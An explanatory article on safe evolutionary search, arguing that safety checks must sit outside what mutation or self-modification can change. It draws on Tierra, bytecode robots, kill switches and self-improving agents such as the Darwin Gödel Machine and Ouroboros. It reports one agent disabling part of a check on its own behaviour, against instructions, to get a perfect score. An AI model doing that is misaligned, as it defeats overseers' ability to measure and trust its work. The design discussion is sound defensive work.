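# Confining Evolutionary Search to Sandboxed Bytecode and Keeping Safety Code Outside the Genome

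## Evolved programs, interpreters and firmware

Genetic programming produces software by trial and selection. A computer makes altered copies of a program, runs each copy, scores its behavior and keeps the best as parents for the next round. When the programs control a machine, this means running many programs that nobody has written or read, most of which control it poorly.

One design for doing this safely confines the search to a small part of the system. Evolution may rewrite a program that uses a simple instruction set and runs on a fixed interpreter. The code that prevents damage sits in another layer, often the device's firmware, that evolution cannot change. The part that evolution may change is the *genome*, and the boundary around it is the *write boundary*. The design draws on several fields that rarely cite one another: digital evolution, operating systems, control engineering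 and, lately, self-improving software agents.

### The evolutionary loop

*Variation* makes the new candidates. Random mutation changes an instruction or a number in a program, and recombination splices parts of two parents together. More recently, a language model often writes the new candidate from the parent program and a request to improve it.

The *fitness evaluator* then runs and scores each candidate, and selection uses the scores to choose the parents. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran this loop on Core War, a 1984 programming game in which small programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. Their software drew a program from an archive, had GPT-4.1 mini modify it, and ran the result against other programs in the simulator. The archive had one slot for each style of play, and a new program replaced the one in its slot if it scored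 higher.

A program that the model wrote in a single attempt beat, on average, 1.7% of 294 programs written by human players. Specialists that were each evolved for 1,000 rounds against one of these human programs together beat 89.1% of them. A single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% on average, because it had adapted to the one opponent used to evaluate it.

Alex Iacob, a PhD student who works on self-improving agents, says in the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that the test limits how far an agent can improve. For a robot, this means that a program that scrapes along the furniture is not penalized unless the evaluator measures scraping.

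### Machine code, bytecode and source code

A program takes several forms on its way to the processor, and evolution can work on any of them.

A compiler has to translate source code, the text that programmers write, before it can run, and most random changes to the characters produce text that the compiler rejects. Traditional genetic programming therefore works on the syntax tree, the branching structure that a compiler builds from the text. As *Using LLVM-based JIT Compilation in Genetic Programming* (2017) explains, recombination swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other, and mutation replaces a branch with a random one. A language model can edit the text directly.

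Machine code consists of the binary instructions that a processor executes. In *An On-Line Method to Evolve Behavior and to Control a Miniature Robot*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1996) evolved machine code directly on a Khepera, a small research robot, to make it avoid obstacles and follow objects. They chose machine code because it ran faster and took less memory than ordinary genetic programming, which matters when a robot has to learn in real time.

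Bytecode looks much like machine code, a row of small numbers that each stand for an operation, but another program, the *interpreter*, executes it. *Image classification by evolving bytecode* (Pike, 2025) describes using random mutation of bytecode to evolve a program that reads handwritten digits. The program started out no better than guessing and improved steadily over 50 generations, but still performed well below neural networks.

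Containment is the guarantee that evolved code affects only what it has permission to affect, and it depends mainly on what sits between the program and the hardware. An evolved machine-code program can do anything the processor allows, which may include overwriting the rest of memory, while a bytecode program can do only what its interpreter was written to allow.

### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray arrived at this argument in 1989. He had first planned a riskier experiment, in which self-replicating programs would compete for space in the memory of a real personal computer. According to Levy (1992), in *Artificial life*, the computer was to be kept off any network, with a "containment facility" label and metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, two researchers at Los Alamos, suggested simulating an imaginary computer inside the real one instead. Programs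 written in the imaginary computer's language would not work anywhere else.

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gave three reasons for running the evolving programs of his system, Tierra, on a virtual computer. The most urgent was that evolving machine code might turn into viruses or worms that nobody could eradicate because they kept changing. On a virtual computer, the same programs would be "nothing more than data on a real computer" and no more dangerous than a text file. The second reason was that a virtual machine can be moved to new hardware. The third was that almost any mutation to real machine code, Ray wrote, would break the program.

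Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* gives a longer account of how the interpreter works. Each evolving program has its own virtual processor, with four working registers (single storage cells), a ten-word stack for temporary values and a pointer to the current instruction. The interpreter repeatedly fetches the instruction under the pointer, decodes its bits into an operation, carries out that operation and moves the pointer on. The real processor never executes the evolved bits. The language has 32 instructions of five bits each, so every five-bit pattern is a valid instruction and a mutated program always decodes.

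Ray started Tierra with one program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself. Tierra flipped about one bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed, and flipped bits more often during copying. It had no separate fitness evaluator; a program's success was the number of copies it left. When memory was 80% full, a fixed routine began removing programs, mostly old or faulty ones.

Parasites appeared in Tierra within a few million instructions. One arose from a mutation that flipped a single bit. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine and its own end with two four-instruction patterns that differed only in that bit. After the mutation, a program treated the start of its copying routine as its own end, so it measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced a 45-instruction offspring with no copying routine. The offspring could still reproduce by running a neighbour's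 copying routine, because Tierra stopped programs from writing over one another but let them read and execute one another's code.

None of this escaped the virtual machine. Ray's explanation relies on the machine's design, which Tierra did not test against deliberate attack. His explanation holds only if the interpreter has no bug that lets an evolved instruction write outside its allotted memory. The interpreter therefore belongs to the *trusted base*, everything that must work correctly for the containment to hold.

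Confinement also gets harder when the evolved program needs to affect something outside its own memory. Ray (1995) faced this problem when planning to run Tierra across a network, as described in *Containment*. When an evolved program executed a "communicate" instruction, the simulation software, "which does not evolve", would interpret it and pass the data to another copy of Tierra through a channel open only between participating machines. Ray also planned hard limits on how much each program could send, and Sun Microsystems hired a security expert to review the project. The communication instruction is an early example of a *host function*, a fixed routine outside the bytecode that evolved code may call and its only way to reach anything beyond its own memory.

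Of Ray's three reasons, the one about brittleness has held up worst. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) took 22 ordinary programs, randomly copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions in the parts exercised by the programs' tests, and ran the tests again. On average, 36.8% of the mutants still passed every test. Assembly code, the readable form of machine code, did no worse than C source (39.6% against 33.9%). Weak tests explain part of this, but even in simple sorting programs whose tests covered every instruction, between 21% and 30% of mutants passed. Tierra's mutations flip single bits, while these changed whole statements or instructions, so Ray may have been right about bit flips. Passing the old tests also doesn't show that a mutant is better than the original. Ray's safety reason is stronger, and people still use it. Kumar and colleagues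 defend Core War as a place for such experiments in nearly the same terms, arguing that evolved code cannot run anywhere else because both the machine and its language are artificial.

### Evolved bytecode on small robots

Tierra's programs had no motors to control, but hobbyists have since put evolved bytecode on devices that do have motors. These devices run *firmware*, a program kept in permanent memory that runs from the moment the device has power. A cheap microcontroller usually has no operating system, so the firmware is its only fixed software and includes the interpreter.

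Spork Factory is a project of this kind on the ATtiny85, an eight-pin chip that cost £2.50. *Spork factory* gives two reasons for not evolving the chip's own machine code. The ATtiny85 stores instructions and data in separate memories, which makes it awkward to change code while it runs, and all kinds of strange programs will always run in a simplified instruction set. Neither reason is about safety, but the separate memories are also useful for safety because an interpreted genome can be stored as data while the interpreter stays in instruction memory.

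*Evolvable hardware* describes how the builder, after some experiments with sound, fitted the chip to a two-wheeled toy with two light sensors and wrote a software simulation of the toy, because the search had to score hundreds of thousands of candidates. A later post, *Spork Factory*, reports the outcome. The genome was 16 bytes. Two of the bytecode instructions read the light sensors and two switched the motors, so these four served as host functions. The evaluator ran each program for 1,000 cycles from each of ten random positions and averaged the robot's final distance from the light.

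Both motors were on at the start, and the first programs to do well turned one off and drove in circles. Later programs connected the sensors to the motors. One successful program ended with a jump that read its target from the seventeenth byte, just past the end of its genome. That byte happened to hold zero, the address of the program's start, so the loop worked. Whoever wrote the interpreter presumably never meant that byte to be part of the program, but that intention played no part in selection.

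The hobby robot "Zero" uses the same chip but evolves in the real world. It has no information about what its pins connect to. Its "DNA" is mostly a long list of pseudo-random numbers, which the fixed code interprets as commands to read a pin into a register, add one register to another, skip a step, or write a register to a pin. *A Perfectly Stupid Robot* explains that the robot runs a program, scores it by how often it sets off a motion detector, and makes several slightly mutated copies of the winner. In one set of runs, each program had four seconds, earned ten points for every instruction cycle in which the detector sensed movement, and lost two points whenever it sent a command to a servo, a motor that turns to a specified angle.

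The pseudo-random list comes from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same list. This saves memory on a chip that has very little. *Flattening Evolution* points out that a mutation to the seed therefore drastically changes the whole program, while a mutation to a single command may do nothing.

In an example from *This Robot is "Armed"*, the detector senses movement, a skip instruction does not trigger, and the program writes a zero to the servo that moves an arm. Zero degrees is outside the servo's range, so the arm swings all the way clockwise. The post describes no code that would reject such a value, though this hardly matters for a light arm on a workbench.

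### A robot with all the layers

A larger machine would need something between the command and the motor. The robot below is an invention, as are its programs and all its numbers. It has two driven wheels and one distance sensor facing forward, and it moves around on a floor. A laptop runs the search: it makes new genomes, sends them to the robot and scores each by how much floor the robot covers in a minute. From genome to motor, the layers are:

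1. The genome is 64 instructions of two bytes each. The first byte selects an operation and the second holds a number. Variation can write here and nowhere else.
2. The validator examines each new genome once, before it runs, and accepts or rejects it. A genome of the wrong length does not get past it. (Linux applies a check of this sort to small programs that users load into its core, and calls it the verifier.)
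3. The interpreter goes through an accepted genome 50 times a second, fetching, decoding and executing as Tierra's does.
4. Three host functions give the program its only contact with the world. One reads the distance sensor, and the other two request a speed for the left or the right wheel.
5. The safety code receives the requests. It limits the current in each motor, reads the distance sensor for itself, and stops the robot when anything is within 10 centimetres ahead, whatever the program has requested.
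6. The motor circuit turns what is left of the request into current, and the wheels turn.

Layers 2 to 5 are firmware. A genome of 64 two-byte instructions has 1,024 bits, so there are $2^{1024}$ possible genomes, or roughly $10^{308}$. Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of them, so any guarantee has to come from the fixed layers and hold for every genome.

Here is a short program that such a search might find:

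```
SENSE   0     ; register A = distance ahead, in cm
LEFT    60    ; request left wheel, 60% forward
RIGHT   60    ; request right wheel, 60% forward
SKIPGT  30    ; if A is greater than 30, skip the next line
RIGHT  -60    ; request right wheel, 60% backward
```

The other 59 instructions do nothing. In each pass, the firmware acts on the last request for each wheel. On open floor, the fourth line skips the fifth, and the robot drives straight ahead. When something comes within 30 centimetres, the fifth line runs, the right wheel reverses, and the robot turns on the spot until the way is clear.

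Now suppose that a mutation flips one bit in the fourth line and changes `SKIPGT`, skip if greater, to `SKIPLT`, skip if less:

```
SKIPLT  30    ; if A is less than 30, skip the next line
```

The behaviour reverses. The robot spins in place on open floor, and if it detects a wall within 30 centimetres, it drives straight at it. At 10 centimetres the safety code stops it. The program keeps requesting 60% forward, 50 times a second, but the robot stands still for the rest of its minute. Selection discards the program because the robot has covered almost no floor. The robot does not hit the wall because the stopping code was not among the 64 instructions that a mutation could change.

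## Why safety code must be outside the genome

The robot's builder could instead have written the stopping check in bytecode and put it in the genome. The robot would have driven the same at first, but after a few dozen generations the check would probably have disappeared, unless the score depended on it.

### The write boundary

Code or data is inside the write boundary if evolution has any way to change it, and outside otherwise. Variation may edit it, or an evolved program may overwrite it while running. Indirect changes also count, such as when an evolved program calls a host function that changes a setting.

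On the example robot, the 64 instructions are inside the boundary. Register A is also inside, because every program that executes `SENSE` writes to it, even though no mutation does. The interpreter and the stopping code are outside, because no instruction writes to firmware memory. If the builder adds a host function that saves settings, including the 10-centimetre stopping distance, that distance is now inside the boundary. An evolved program can then set it to zero, even though the stopping code that relies on it is still outside.

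A builder could also leave the check among the 64 instructions and have the search program on the laptop skip those lines when it makes mutations. The check is then outside the boundary, regardless of where it is in memory, as long as the running program can't overwrite it either. Its protection then depends on the search program, which evolution must also be unable to change.

### The argument

The case for keeping safety code outside has three premises:

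1. Variation can change any part of the genome.
2. Selection keeps what the score rewards. A check that lowers the score tends to disappear, and nothing preserves a check that leaves the score alone.
3. A guard that protects the check is open to the same changes if it is in the genome too.

It follows that a check which has to hold whatever evolution does must be outside the write boundary.

Variation can, almost by definition, change any part of the genome. A language model's edits are less random than a mutation routine's, but a model with permission to edit a whole file can edit any line of it.

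How quickly a check disappears is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that the check takes ten instructions, that each instruction has a 1% chance of mutating in each generation, and that the score does not depend on the check at all. The ten instructions get through one generation unchanged with probability $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90. For 100 generations the figure is

$$(0.99^{10})^{100} = 0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

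or about 1 in 23,000. The odds are already worse than even after seven generations. A larger population barely helps, because without selection the same figure is the expected share of intact copies in a population of any size. Among 1,000 genomes, the expected number of intact checks after 100 generations is 0.04.

Some mutations would change the check without breaking it, as Schulte and colleagues found for ordinary software. If a third of mutations were harmless, the chance that the check still worked after 100 generations would rise to about 1 in 800.

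Selection against the check speeds its loss, but at this mutation rate it matters less than mutation does. Suppose a robot without the check covers 5% more floor, and genomes leave offspring in proportion to floor covered. If one robot in 1,000 lacked the check and no other check mutated, its descendants would need about 140 generations to outnumber the rest. By then, random mutation would have ruined nearly all the checks. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, similarly concluded that *E. coli* that specialized on one nutrient over many generations did so mainly by accumulating neutral mutations, and only secondarily because the lost abilities were a burden.

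Evolved programs also lose functions that are not rewarded. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* (Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski, 2015) uses Avida, a system in which self-copying programs earn extra processor time by computing logic functions. It builds on an earlier experiment in which programs able to compute several functions evolved with a reward for only one, EQU, and lost most of the others.

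Recent results on language-model agents support the same conclusion, but less directly. *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with non-evolving ones on the same tasks. In 514 cases only the self-evolving agent failed on safety, and in 242 only the non-evolving one did. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tracked models that trained on data they had generated themselves, and their safety declined a little with each round. Neither result shows that losing a check that uses resources was the cause, and retraining a model is a different process from mutating and selecting programs. But both show that safe behavior can weaken even when nobody is trying to remove it.

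### Guards inside the genome

Adding a guard to the genome does not reliably protect the safety check, because mutations hit the guard as often as they hit anything else. The guard is a few more instructions that compare the check with a stored copy and restore it if the two differ. Mutations also hit the stored copy, and then a working guard replaces a good check with a bad one. A second guard could protect the first, but the genome is finite, so the last guard has no protection. Two guards could protect each other, but only until mutations hit both in the same generation.

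Extra copies of the check delay its loss. After ten generations without selection, a single copy is intact with probability 0.37, and at least one of three copies is intact with probability 0.75. After 100 generations, the chance that at least one of the three is intact is only about 1 in 7,700.

Biologists have had this problem with engineered microbes. A *kill switch* is a set of genes that kills the cell on a signal, to keep the organism from spreading where it isn't wanted. Once the switch fires, only cells with a broken switch leave offspring. Rottinghaus, Ferreiro and colleagues (2022), in *Genetically stable CRISPR-based kill switches for engineered microbes*, built a kill switch into a gut bacterium and sequenced cells that survived. Most had mutations affecting the same component. When the team put four copies of that component into the bacterium, the switch failed at a different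 component instead. *Towards the development of a CRISPR-Cas9 based kill switch for Saccharomyces cerevisiae* also reports yeast cells that escaped through mutations in more than one part of the switch.

Rottinghaus's team eventually made a durable switch by also duplicating the second component, disabling genes that drive mutation, and tying the switch's DNA to a gene the cell needs to live. The switch still killed cells efficiently after 224 generations, which is good evidence that a check inside a genome can last. But the team applied the killing signal only to samples taken every few days. The cells grew without it for those generations, so selection for broken switches was much weaker than it would be under regular use. Bacteria also mutate far more slowly than the programs in the calculation above.

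### A proof for self-modifying programs

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the argument for programs that rewrite themselves. Their program consists of a working body and an encoded description of that body. The body has a kernel that runs the rewriting loop, a block of settings that identifies an evaluator $V$ and a modifier $M$, and a remainder that can hold anything. At each step, the program reads its own source code $e$, simulates it for at most $T$ steps, evaluates the result and writes a successor:

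$$e' = M(V(f_T(e))),$$

where $f_T$ is the simulation.

The proof assumes that the program can recover its own source exactly, that it can compute where each part begins and ends, and that each successor is complete before it starts to run. The simulation, the evaluator and the modifier must also finish on every input.

By Theorem A1, any such program can reach any source code $t$ through a finite sequence of steps in which every program before the last is still a working self-improver. Every region of the body changes along some such sequence. The proof uses a modifier that steps through all possible contents of the free part of the body, and an evaluator that accepts everything. Eventually the free part contains $t$, and one more step outputs it. Replacing the kernel needs more care because the kernel itself carries out the replacement. The program copies a new kernel into the free part,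 switches execution to it, and only then overwrites the old one.

The corollary, "No internal hard invariants", applies this to safety. Any region that encodes a safety rule can be rewritten by some sequence of steps. An evaluator that vetoes such changes gives only revocable protection, because its own code can also be rewritten. Preserving the rule unconditionally requires something outside the program that the program cannot modify, such as an external runtime, hardware or an institution.

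The proof shows only that having this structure does not by itself protect a safety rule. It gives no probability that a particular program will delete one. By the paper's own definitions, each step depends on the program's existing modifier and evaluator, so a program whose modifier always returns the source unchanged never changes. The proof avoids this case by choosing a convenient modifier and evaluator. A program whose modifier never changes the safety rule or the modifier itself would keep the rule forever, but such a program in effect has a write boundary within its own source code and depends on the modifier to enforce it.

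The theorem also does not cover the example robot, because the robot's genome does not compute its own edits. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang treat blind mutation separately and note that it may reach any outcome in the limit. Any two of the robot's 64-instruction genomes differ in at most 64 places, so mutation can turn one into the other with at most 64 single-instruction changes, if selection lets the intermediate genomes survive.

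The paper also calls human and institutional oversight "presently the only" boundary of the required kind. That doesn't follow from the corollary, which also lists runtimes and hardware. For a robot's stopping code, memory that the evolved program cannot write to is enough.

### Rewarding the check

If selection keeps what the score rewards, the builder could reward the safety check. Suppose the robot has no stopping code in firmware and the evaluator subtracts points for every collision. Genomes that stop the robot in time then score higher, and selection can preserve the check indefinitely. This works only if the test floor has obstacles, the evaluator detects collisions, and the penalty outweighs whatever the robot gains by not stopping.

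Even then, the protection covers the population and not each robot. If the check is ten instructions long and each instruction has a 1% chance of mutating, 9.6% of new genomes in every generation have an altered check, however strongly the score rewards an intact one. The evaluator identifies the dangerous ones by running them, which can crash the robot. Running them in a simulator avoids those crashes to the extent that the simulator models the robot correctly.

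A check can also survive without its own reward if the program needs the same instructions for a rewarded function. In Avida, every population descended from two of the ancestors kept the unrewarded function OR along with EQU. In both ancestors, removing any instruction that OR needed also broke EQU, so a mutant that lost OR also lost the reward for EQU. *Prolonging genetic circuit stability through adaptive evolution of overlapping genes* describes a similar method in bacteria, where overlapping a toxin gene with a gene for making an amino acid protected the toxin gene from some disabling mutations. The protection works only when the cell's food lacks the amino acid, because otherwise the cell doesn't need the gene for making it.

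Ostrowski and colleagues then tested how strong such ties between functions are. They rewarded one function and punished the other, with 100 populations for each combination, and evolution separated most pairs. Some populations, however, kept computing the function AND despite the penalty because another function, EQU, depended on it. Even so, EQU improved most once a population had found a way to compute it without AND. If a safety check holds performance back, the best performers may well be the programs that have separated it from the code they need.

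### Requiring a proof

A stricter approach is to forbid any change until the system has proved that it is an improvement. This is the idea of the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described. The machine starts with a program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment and its *utility function*, the formula for what it should maximize. It may rewrite itself only after proving that

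$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep searching}),$$

where $u$ is the expected utility. Since "keep searching" includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later, any rewrite that passes is the best available, provided that the axioms are consistent and the utility function has a formal definition.

Random drift cannot remove a check from such a machine. A check whose removal would lower the utility is safe as long as the axioms are true of the real world as well as consistent, since consistent axioms can still describe a sensor wrongly. But if the utility function counts only floor covered, and the axioms include no penalty for hitting furniture, there may be quite a short proof that the robot would do better without its stopping code, and the machine would delete the code once it found that proof.

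The Gödel machine's proof requirement isn't permanent. Schmidhuber allows the machine to rewrite its axioms, its proof searcher and its utility function if the new version is provably better by the old standard. Only the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs, cannot be rewritten. In an environment where endlessly repeating one action earns the most reward, the machine may delete its proof searcher to save time. A safety check in the rewritable code is therefore protected only to the extent that keeping it raises expected utility.

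### Testing instead of proving

Proofs of this kind are impractical for most real software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent reads its performance logs, proposes a new feature and edits its source to add it. The system then scores the new agent on programming tasks. It keeps every agent that still runs and can still edit code, and when choosing parents for new agents, it favors those with high scores and few offspring.

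After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks tested from SWE-bench, a set of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. When the original, unmodified agent made all the edits, progress tapered off early.

The system has a partial write boundary. An agent can change its tools, prompts and workflow, but not the language model, which stays the same during a run, or the code that keeps the archive and selects parents. Every agent also runs in a sandbox with a time limit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues report no sign of harmful or malicious behavior.

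In a reported side experiment, one agent earned a perfect score by disabling part of a check on its own behavior, against its instructions and without solving the underlying problem. The part it disabled was in code it could edit.

This is a single case, and the check measured performance rather than preventing physical damage. It is still the clearest software example here of the argument, because the system could modify the check, removing it raised the score, and an instruction to leave it alone did not protect it. Preventing the system from modifying any of the fitness evaluator is a separate problem. The paper suggests that future work give such systems an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

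### Reviewing each change

In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent of the same name that rewrites its own tools, prompts and core code. A panel of language models reviews each change before the agent adopts it. The software takes a fingerprint of the proposed change before and after the review and aborts if the two differ, so the agent cannot get approval for one edit and then adopt another. The owner chooses whether the agent may edit none of its own code, everything except the files that govern it, or those files as well, subject to review.

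One long-running copy of the agent, named Hope, made 1,085 changes to itself in 161 days. Its reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of attempted changes, but they can only stop a bad change if they recognize it as bad. Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models can have the same blind spots as the agent. The review logic is also part of the code that the agent edits, so in the most permissive mode a careless review could approve a change that weakens every later review.

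The most important controls in Ouroboros do not depend on review. A separate launcher starts and supervises the agent, and an emergency stop command goes to the supervisor before the agent can process it. The spending limit is also outside the agent. The designers let the agent evolve almost everything except the power to stop it, which largely follows the principle of keeping safety code outside the genome. They report no case in which the agent resisted a shutdown, but this is one lineage and nobody tried to make it resist.

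They also found that a boundary may not be where its designers think it is. In some early benchmark runs, the agent inherited the operator's home directory, and its retries could leave files on the operator's real desktop. The team gave later runs separate folders, but noted that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than agreed file paths can provide.

### Errors outside the boundary

The code outside the boundary can still be wrong. If the robot needs 15 centimetres to stop at full speed, firmware that brakes at 10 will let it hit the wall in every generation, and evolution can't repair the firmware. The search may also find cases that the builder overlooked. The example robot's only distance sensor faces forward, so changing both wheel requests in its program from 60 to -60 would send it backwards into the nearest wall, even with the stopping code working as written.

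## What the instruction set lets evolved code do

The example robot's genome cannot change the stopping distance because no instruction writes to firmware memory. The builder chooses the instructions, and evolution can only combine them, so the firmware needs no code to detect or block such a write.

Limiting what programs can affect need not limit what they can compute. Core War's language is Turing-complete, which means that with enough memory and time it can compute anything that any computer can. But Kumar and colleagues describe the game's memory as a circle, typically of 8,000 cells, where addresses past the last cell wrap around to the first, so programs cannot address anything outside it. This contains the programs as a group but does not protect them from each other, since they may read, overwrite and execute one another's code.

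### One pass through the interpreter

The robot's operations so far use no memory and cannot loop. Suppose the builder adds 16 bytes of memory for evolved programs, `LOAD` and `STORE` operations to read and write it, and a `JUMP` to any instruction. The interpreter now runs the following 50 times a second:

```
budget = 200
pc = 0                                 ; number of the next instruction
while budget > 0 and pc < 64:
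    op, n = genome[pc]                 ; fetch both bytes
    pc = pc + 1
    choose by op:                      ; decode and execute
        SENSE:   A = read_distance()
        LEFT:    request_left(n)
        RIGHT:   request_right(n)
        SKIPGT:  if A > n then pc = pc + 1
        SKIPLT:  if A < n then pc = pc + 1
        LOAD:    A = memory[n AND 15]  ; force address into 0-15
        STORE:   memory[n AND 15] = A
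        JUMP:    pc = n AND 63         ; force target into 0-63
        other:   do nothing
    budget = budget - 1
```

The expression `n AND 15` keeps only the lowest four bits of `n`, so the result is always from 0 to 15. If a mutation produces `STORE 200`, the program writes to cell 8. `STORE` is the only operation that writes to memory, so none of the $2^{1024}$ possible genomes can change the stopping distance, provided that the interpreter has no defect. Because every instruction includes its own number, the interpreter never reads a jump target from beyond the end of the genome, which Spork Factory's interpreter did.

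The interpreter has to force each address into range when it uses it. Third Bit's *The Problem* specifies a teaching machine with 256 words of memory, so that any address fits in one byte. But in Third Bit's *A Virtual Machine*, the store instruction takes its address from a register, and the add instruction puts no limit on the sum it leaves there. Adding 200 to 200 gives address 400. The example is written in Python, where storing to that address would normally stop the interpreter with an error. The same line in C, a common firmware language, could overwrite whatever came after the memory array.

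The budget is there because of `JUMP`. A genome that begins with `JUMP 0` would otherwise loop forever, and if the firmware runs the safety code after each pass, the safety code would never run again. With a budget of 200, the pass ends after 200 instructions. *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) notes that some earlier work avoided the problem by leaving jumps out of the evolved programs. Leaving them out guarantees that a program ends but also rules out useful loops.

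### Host functions

The robot's program can affect the world only through what its three host functions do with whatever values it passes them.

Suppose that `LEFT` set the voltage of the left motor directly. The current through a motor is roughly

$$I = \frac{V - E}{R},$$

where $V$ is the applied voltage, $R$ is the resistance of the winding and $E$ is the voltage that the motor generates by turning. Take a 6-volt motor with a resistance of 2 ohms. From a standstill, $E$ is zero and full voltage drives 3 amperes through it. At full speed, $E$ is close to 6 volts and the current is small. If the program now switches to full reverse, the current is $(-6-6)/2 = -6$ amperes, twice the standstill current and four times the heat. One mutation that changes a sign is enough to cause this.

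A function that requests a speed only stores a number. After each pass, the firmware takes the last number stored for each wheel, limits it to the permitted range and changes the voltage gradually, so calling the function 200 times in one pass has no more effect than calling it once. The safety code can also override the request before it becomes a voltage. A function that set the voltage directly would bypass the safety code, and the robot could then hit the wall even with the firmware unchanged.

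Host functions can also let a genome run too long without exceeding its instruction budget. *Security model*, the documentation of a WebAssembly runtime that works with the Erlang language, calls them "the real attack surface" and warns that an instruction budget limits work but not time. A host function uses none of the budget while it waits. If the robot measured distance by ultrasound and `SENSE` waited up to 25 milliseconds for an echo, a genome that looped through `SENSE` instructions could lengthen a pass from a fiftieth of a second to about five seconds. The builder can fix this by having the firmware measure the distance in the background, so that `SENSE` returns the latest reading at once.

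A host function that can call back into the evolved program creates a similar gap, because each callback might start with a fresh budget. The runtime in *Security model* prevents this by counting all callbacks against one budget.

### Programs that always run

An instruction set has *closure* if every byte string of the right length is a runnable program. Tierra has it, and so does the example robot, because unassigned operation codes do nothing and the interpreter forces every address into range. Third Bit's machine does not have it because an unknown operation stops the interpreter with an error.

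Closure helps the search because every mutant gets a score. It also helps containment because the builder has to define what the interpreter does with every possible instruction. Closure doesn't make the programs useful, though. Only eight of the robot's 256 operation codes do anything, so a randomly chosen code has a 97% chance of doing nothing.

A robot instruction is two bytes long, so there are only 65,536 possible instructions, and the builder can test each of them. At the robot's top speed of 10,000 instructions a second, this takes about seven seconds. Testing each instruction with all 256 values of register A takes 28 minutes. These tests can confirm that no single instruction writes outside the 16 bytes or requests a speed outside the range.

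Testing each instruction separately doesn't show what sequences of instructions do. `LEFT 100` and `LEFT -100` both pass, but a program can request full speed forward when the wall is far and full speed backward when it is near, making the robot rock back and forth in front of the wall until the battery is empty. Testing sequences soon becomes impractical. Testing all pairs of instructions from a single starting state would take about ten days, and all sequences of three about 2,700 years.

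In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started a simulation with 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 byte values were instructions, which moved a pointer, added or subtracted one, copied a single byte or controlled a loop. The software repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result for a limited number of steps and split it again. There was no fitness score. In 40% of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves took over within 16,000 rounds.

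No single instruction in that language copies a program, so testing the ten instructions one by one would not have revealed the behavior. A takeover happened within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs, so the behavior was usually not present by chance at the start.

A program may not have a single list of instructions. Many processors have instructions of different lengths, so the same bytes can mean different things depending on where decoding begins. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports experiments with the Z80, a real 8-bit processor design, that produced programs using this. In one program, two bytes form a copy instruction if execution jumps to them. If execution arrives from the preceding code instead, they are part of the address in a longer instruction, and the program copies nothing. This can't happen in the example robot because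 all its instructions are two bytes long and `JUMP` counts in whole instructions.

### How the instruction set affects evolution

Evolution does not always find the programs a language can express. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a Turing-complete language with only one instruction. Self-copying programs often took over when the experimenters inserted one by hand, but none arose from random bytes, even after billions of executions. The shortest one they wrote was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. By contrast, in a version of the language Forth where a single byte could copy itself, self-copying programs took over in almost all runs within 1,000 rounds.

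The builder can make a behavior less likely to evolve, without forbidding it, by choosing an instruction set in which that behavior needs a long, exact sequence of instructions. This protection is weak, because a long sequence may not be improbable if selection favors it or a language model writes the code.

*Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (Bryson and Ofria, 2013) is the broadest study of how instruction sets affect the search. It tested 25 modified versions of Avida's standard virtual processor, which has three registers and 26 instructions. The six kinds of change included more registers, more precise control over which registers an instruction uses, and new kinds of jump. For each version, 200 populations evolved in each of seven environments, which rewarded tasks such as logic functions, the Fibonacci sequence, sorting ten numbers and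 following a path.

Most changes to the instruction set made little difference. Seventeen of the 25 versions, including those that added registers or search instructions, showed no clear trend. Evolution did about as well on most tasks even with 16 registers, which made the instruction set 50% larger. More precise control over registers helped more widely, and it nearly tripled median success in the environment with 77 logic functions.

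Avida's standard input/output instruction outputs a number and takes in a new one together. Splitting it into two instructions raised median success by 21% on the 77 logic functions and by 17% on the Fibonacci task, but success at sorting fell to almost zero. Bryson and Ofria suggest that programs had probably been earning rewards without sorting. Ten random numbers are sometimes partly in order, so a program could earn a reward by returning them unchanged. This took one mutation with the combined instruction but two with separate instructions. The earlier score would therefore have mostly measured luck, and even the best populations never reached 1% of full success at sorting.

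For the example robot, the result favors keeping `SENSE` separate from the wheel requests. It also suggests that a builder can add instructions without much harm to the search. It doesn't show that a builder can safely remove them, because Bryson and Ofria chose changes they expected to help, and none of their versions removed instructions for containment.

Zyme, the language used in the digit-reading experiment, is an attempt to design bytecode for evolution from the start. Its programs are strands of bytes that bind to one another by approximate matching, loosely like molecules in a cell. According to the Zyme project page, any binary data is valid bytecode, so programs cannot crash, though they may return nothing. The page also describes unplanned interactions between parts of a program as a source of useful variation. Most languages try to prevent such interactions, but an interpreter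 that confines their effects can allow them.

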